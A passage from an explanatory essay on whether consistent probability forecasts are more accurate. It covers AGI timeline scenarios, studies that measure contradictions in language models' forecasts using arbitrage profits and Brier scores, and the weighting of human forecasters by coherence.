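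The objection is much stronger against the full scenario than against its date for AGI. AGI could arrive in 2027 without China stealing a model or AI killing anyone. By the implication rule, AGI by the end of 2027 must be at least as likely as the full scenario, and could be much more likely. A sceptic of the AGI forecast has to dispute the steps that lead to AGI, especially the claim that automated coding would make the rest of AI research much faster.

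Leaving out every unlikely event would not make a scenario realistic either. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years.

Detail also makes a forecast easier to test before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate ones. AI 2027 included many, so it was possible to tell within a year that progress was slower than predicted.

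Betting is a less practical test for forecasts this extreme. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but admitted that the bet wouldn't work for people who expect doom or utopia soon after AGI. Such people might never be able to spend their winnings. They could still bet on a milestone that should come earlier, such as a company laying off all its programmers.

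## Language models tested for contradictory forecasts

We can't yet check whether consistent forecasters are more accurate about AGI, because most of the questions won't resolve for years. Language models are easier to study because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions, each in a separate session so it can't see its earlier answers, and can choose questions that resolve within weeks. So far, the more consistent models have also tended to be more accurate, but removing contradictions from a model's forecasts has not reliably improved their accuracy.

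### Writing questions that must agree

In 2024 Paleka and colleagues built a system that writes related questions, asks a model to answer them and measures how badly the answers conflict. They started with 242 questions from Manifold and Metaculus that had resolved between May and mid-August of that year, and added 1,000 based on news articles. Questions written from an article usually resolve yes, because the event has happened, so a language model also produced variants by changing the details. For example, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest became one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane. All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended.

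OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned the questions into groups whose answers must obey a rule of probability. The paper has ten such rules, and the table gives a simple example of each of the main four.

| Check | Questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will it rain tomorrow? Will it stay dry? | The two chances add up to 100% |
| Implication | Will more than 10 mm of rain fall? Will any rain fall? | The chance of 10 mm can't exceed the chance of any rain |
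| Conjunction | Will it rain? Will there be a rail strike? Will both happen? | The chance of both lies between the floor and the ceiling set by the other two |
| Conditional | Will it rain? If it rains, will the match be cancelled? Will it rain and the match be cancelled? | The first chance times the second equals the third |

Combining questions at random would produce absurd ones, such as a question about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Another model call rejected groups of questions that lacked the intended logical relationship. Some badly worded groups may have remained, which could make a consistent forecaster look inconsistent.

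### Turning a contradiction into a profit

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the largest profit it would guarantee to a trader, whatever happens. They treat the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule, so a trader who moves the probability of the actual outcome from p to r earns ln(r/p) dollars.

Suppose a model gives a football team a 60% chance of winning its next match and a 60% chance of not winning it. A trader moves both prices to 50%. If the team wins, she earns

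ln(0.50/0.60) + ln(0.50/0.40) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

If the team doesn't win, the two terms change places and the total is the same, so she makes 4.1 cents either way. For any forecast p of an event and q of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A model fails a check if the profit is at least one cent, about what a trader could make if the model gave an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they guarantee a profit of 5.7 cents. This seems reasonable, since the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% the model gave.

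### Whether consistent models forecast better

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

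The next table shows how often o1-mini failed each check, and how strongly the size of the contradictions correlated with the Brier score across all the models. A positive correlation means models with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, market questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
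| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of its time, yet it failed the negation check more than half the time. It did better on implication, probably because that check is easier. Negation allows only one answer to the second question once the model has answered the first, while implication allows a whole range.

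The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. The implication check was much weaker, so an AGI forecast and a milestone forecast being in the right order is little evidence that either is accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also tried a measure that allows for random error. It compares each contradiction with the errors we would expect from a forecaster who estimated every probability by simulating the future 400 times. With this measure, the overall correlations rise to 0.85 for market questions and 0.66 for news questions.

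These correlations come from at most 14 combinations of model and prompt, since the analysis left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. They may also arise because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a test of university-level knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions, slightly lower than those for consistency. With so few models, the difference is too small to show that consistency predicts forecasting accuracy better than knowledge does.

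The main advantage of consistency is that it can be measured before the outcomes are known. The paper includes a benchmark of 3,000 checks, 300 of each kind, built from 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. On this benchmark, GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and only 7% of the implication checks. Until the questions resolve, we won't know whether consistency predicts accuracy as well over several years as it did over a few months in 2024.

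### Removing the contradictions

If consistent models forecast better, correcting a model's contradictions might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program writes a related one, asks the model both, and finds the consistent probabilities that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit. It then reports the new probability for the original question as its forecast.

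ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the chosen check. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of one question, each reworded from the one before. For the first wording, ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts and gives about 55%. For the second, it combines the second and third and gives about 65%. Applying the program again to its own forecasts brings them closer together.

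The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the news questions after four rounds of adjustment. The adjustment in the last row uses the law of total probability, with a new related question in each round.

| Check used for adjustment | Failures on that check, before and after | Conjunction failures | Conditional failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
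| Rewording | 27% → 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 27% → 20% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

The program made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy. Adjusting for negation made both consistency on the other checks and accuracy worse. The model may have answered the negated questions less accurately, in which case the program was mixing a good forecast with a poor one. Adjusting for rewording improved the Brier score slightly, perhaps because averaging several answers to the same question removes some random error.

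Using all ten checks might work better, but it takes 49 model calls per question. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model like GPT-4o mini. Training a model to be consistent would avoid that cost, but the model could learn to pass the checks without learning to forecast. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, rewording and total-probability checks.

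### Why a repaired forecast can get worse

The negative result seems to conflict with a theorem that Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. The theorem covers any scoring rule that rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. For every inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set would get a better total score however the events turned out.

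The theorem is about the total score, so an individual forecast can still get worse. Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten, and Ana and Ben each repeat their own forecasts every day.

| | Chance of rain | Chance of a dry day | Brier score, rain | Brier score, dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 80% | 0.5200 | 0.5200 | 0.5200 |
| Ben | 75% | 35% | 0.1625 | 0.1825 | 0.1725 |
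| Ben, after repair | 70% | 30% | 0.1700 | 0.1700 | 0.1700 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly consistent but badly wrong. Ben's are much better, despite contradicting each other, because they are close to the truth. Taking five points off each of his forecasts removes the contradiction and improves his total score whether or not it rains. But his forecast of rain becomes less accurate, because it was the better of the two and the change moves it away from 80%. Paleka and colleagues scored ArbitrageForecaster only on the original questions, so the theorem did not guarantee any improvement.

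Removing a contradiction also helps much less than learning something about the weather. Ben gains 0.0025 by removing his contradiction, while Ana would gain 0.35 by switching to his repaired forecasts.

### Betting against forecasts of share prices

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested newer models on questions whose logical relationships are known exactly. They chose 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two shares for each day. They gave the models each share's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked them to forecast the next day's return. The four possible ranges were a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" meant more than one standard deviation of the recent returns.

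The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "any fall" or "anything but a large rise", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. A program then found the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of at most one dollar.

In one example, a model gave a small fall a 40.00% chance, a small rise 38.33%, and either of the two 81.67%. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader can buy a third of a share in each of the first two events and sell a third of a share in the combined event. The payouts cancel out, and she keeps a third of the 3.34-point difference, or about 1.1 cents.

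The program checks all the forecasts together, so it can catch contradictions that checks on pairs miss. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three horses a 50% chance of winning a race and says that no two can both win. Every pair passes the conjunction check, since two 50% chances are compatible with a 0% chance of both. But the three chances add up to 150%. If a share in a horse pays $1 when that horse wins, a trader who sells a third of a share in each collects 50 cents and pays out at most 33 cents.

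The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit also equals the largest change to any one probability in the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent. For Mistral's forecasts, that change averaged about 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also among the 15 models tested, are newer than GPT-OSS-120B but were less consistent, so consistency on this test must depend on more than general ability.

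The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the rankings by consistency and by accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This may be partly because a model could do well on this task just by giving sensible long-run frequencies, which would also make it consistent. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, someone who knew only its shape would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. None of the models seems to have had much insight into the next day's prices.

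### How the wording changes the answer

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Contradictions increased when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and most when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some irrelevant remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

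Questions that linked two shares or several days also produced more contradictions. Contradictions in forecasts of a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead allowed guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents, more than three times the figure for the next day. This may be a reason for caution in using language models for long-range forecasts, although share prices are very different from AI milestones.

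When the model saw all 14 events in one prompt, its contradictions almost disappeared. This takes much less computation than ArbitrageForecaster, but Andrews and Sarkar don't claim it makes the forecasts more accurate. They suggest training models to consider related events before answering, with the guaranteed profit as a penalty.

Both papers find that consistency correlates with accuracy, and both use methods that can measure consistency before any question resolves. Paleka and colleagues cover a much wider range of subjects, but their small groups of questions can miss contradictions like the one about the three horses, and language models wrote the questions. Andrews and Sarkar avoid both problems, but they test only forecasts of share prices. Only Paleka and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's contradictions improves its accuracy, so the evidence against such corrections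 comes from one fairly weak model.

### Giving more weight to consistent people

Consistency has been more useful with human forecasters. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for combining forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip some questions, and reports "competitive forecasting gains" over other methods. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) explains that those forecasts were about sport and the economy, and that giving consistent people more weight improved the group's accuracy.

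In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 psychology students to estimate the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The researchers used the related answers to correct inconsistencies in each student's probabilities and to decide how much weight to give the student. In the best case, these two steps together made the combined estimates 30% more accurate than a simple average.

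*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) illustrates the weighting with two flu experts who estimate the chance that the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 50% that it will and 10% that it won't, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 70% and 30% for Amira, and 30% and 70% for Benito. Amira's forecasts are twice as far from consistent as Benito's, so she gets less weight.

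The table uses a formula from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, in which a person's weight falls exponentially with the size of their contradiction. The researcher has to choose a setting, β, that determines how steeply the weight falls.

| β | Amira's weight | Combined chance of a pandemic in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 46% | 49% |
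| 10 | 20% | 38% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 30% |

When β is high, the group's forecast is almost entirely Benito's, although the only evidence in his favour is that his numbers add up to 80% and Amira's to 60%. Collins and colleagues found that weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when it strongly favoured the most consistent people.

There are two possible reasons why giving more weight to consistent people's answers can work. In some tasks, such as combining a test result with the frequency of a disease, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so anyone who breaks them gets it wrong. In others, consistency is a sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon will easily give consistent answers, while one who is guessing may not.

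Consistency is weaker evidence of a person's knowledge when the questions make it easy to achieve. A student who sees all four statements together can make her numbers consistent without knowing anything about the moon landing. The same may be true of a model that sees all 14 share-price events at once. Collins and colleagues also found that consistency on one task was only a limited guide to accuracy on another, so consistent election forecasts are only a weak reason to trust the same person's AGI forecasts.

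Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no reliable link between consistency and accuracy. Collins and colleagues attribute this to small samples and to a measure in which opposite errors could cancel out. Later research found that superforecasters were more consistent than other forecasters. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that, in another experiment, repairing contradictions "invariably" improved accuracy. The usual repair can't make the total Brier score worse, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

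### Which forecast to change

Amira's forecasts of 50% and 10% can't both be right, but we can't tell from the contradiction alone which is wrong. If she thought hard about the 50% and guessed the 10%, she should change the 10% to 50%. If she thought hard about the 10%, she should raise her forecast of a pandemic in 2019 from 50% to 90%.

Someone who can't ask her has to choose a rule, and reasonable rules disagree.

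| Repair | Chance of a pandemic in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Keep the first forecast | 50% |
| Add the same number of points to both | 70% |
| Use the trader's prices, as ArbitrageForecaster does | 75% |
| Multiply both by the same factor | 83% |
| Keep the second forecast | 90% |

All five results are consistent, and none of the rules uses information about influenza. To choose among them, we would need to know how Amira arrived at each number, or have other evidence about the pandemic.

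Similarly, a forecaster might give AGI a much higher probability than the film but expect few exceptions. She can resolve this by lowering her AGI forecast, raising her film forecast or accepting more exceptions, but she needs evidence about AI to decide which.
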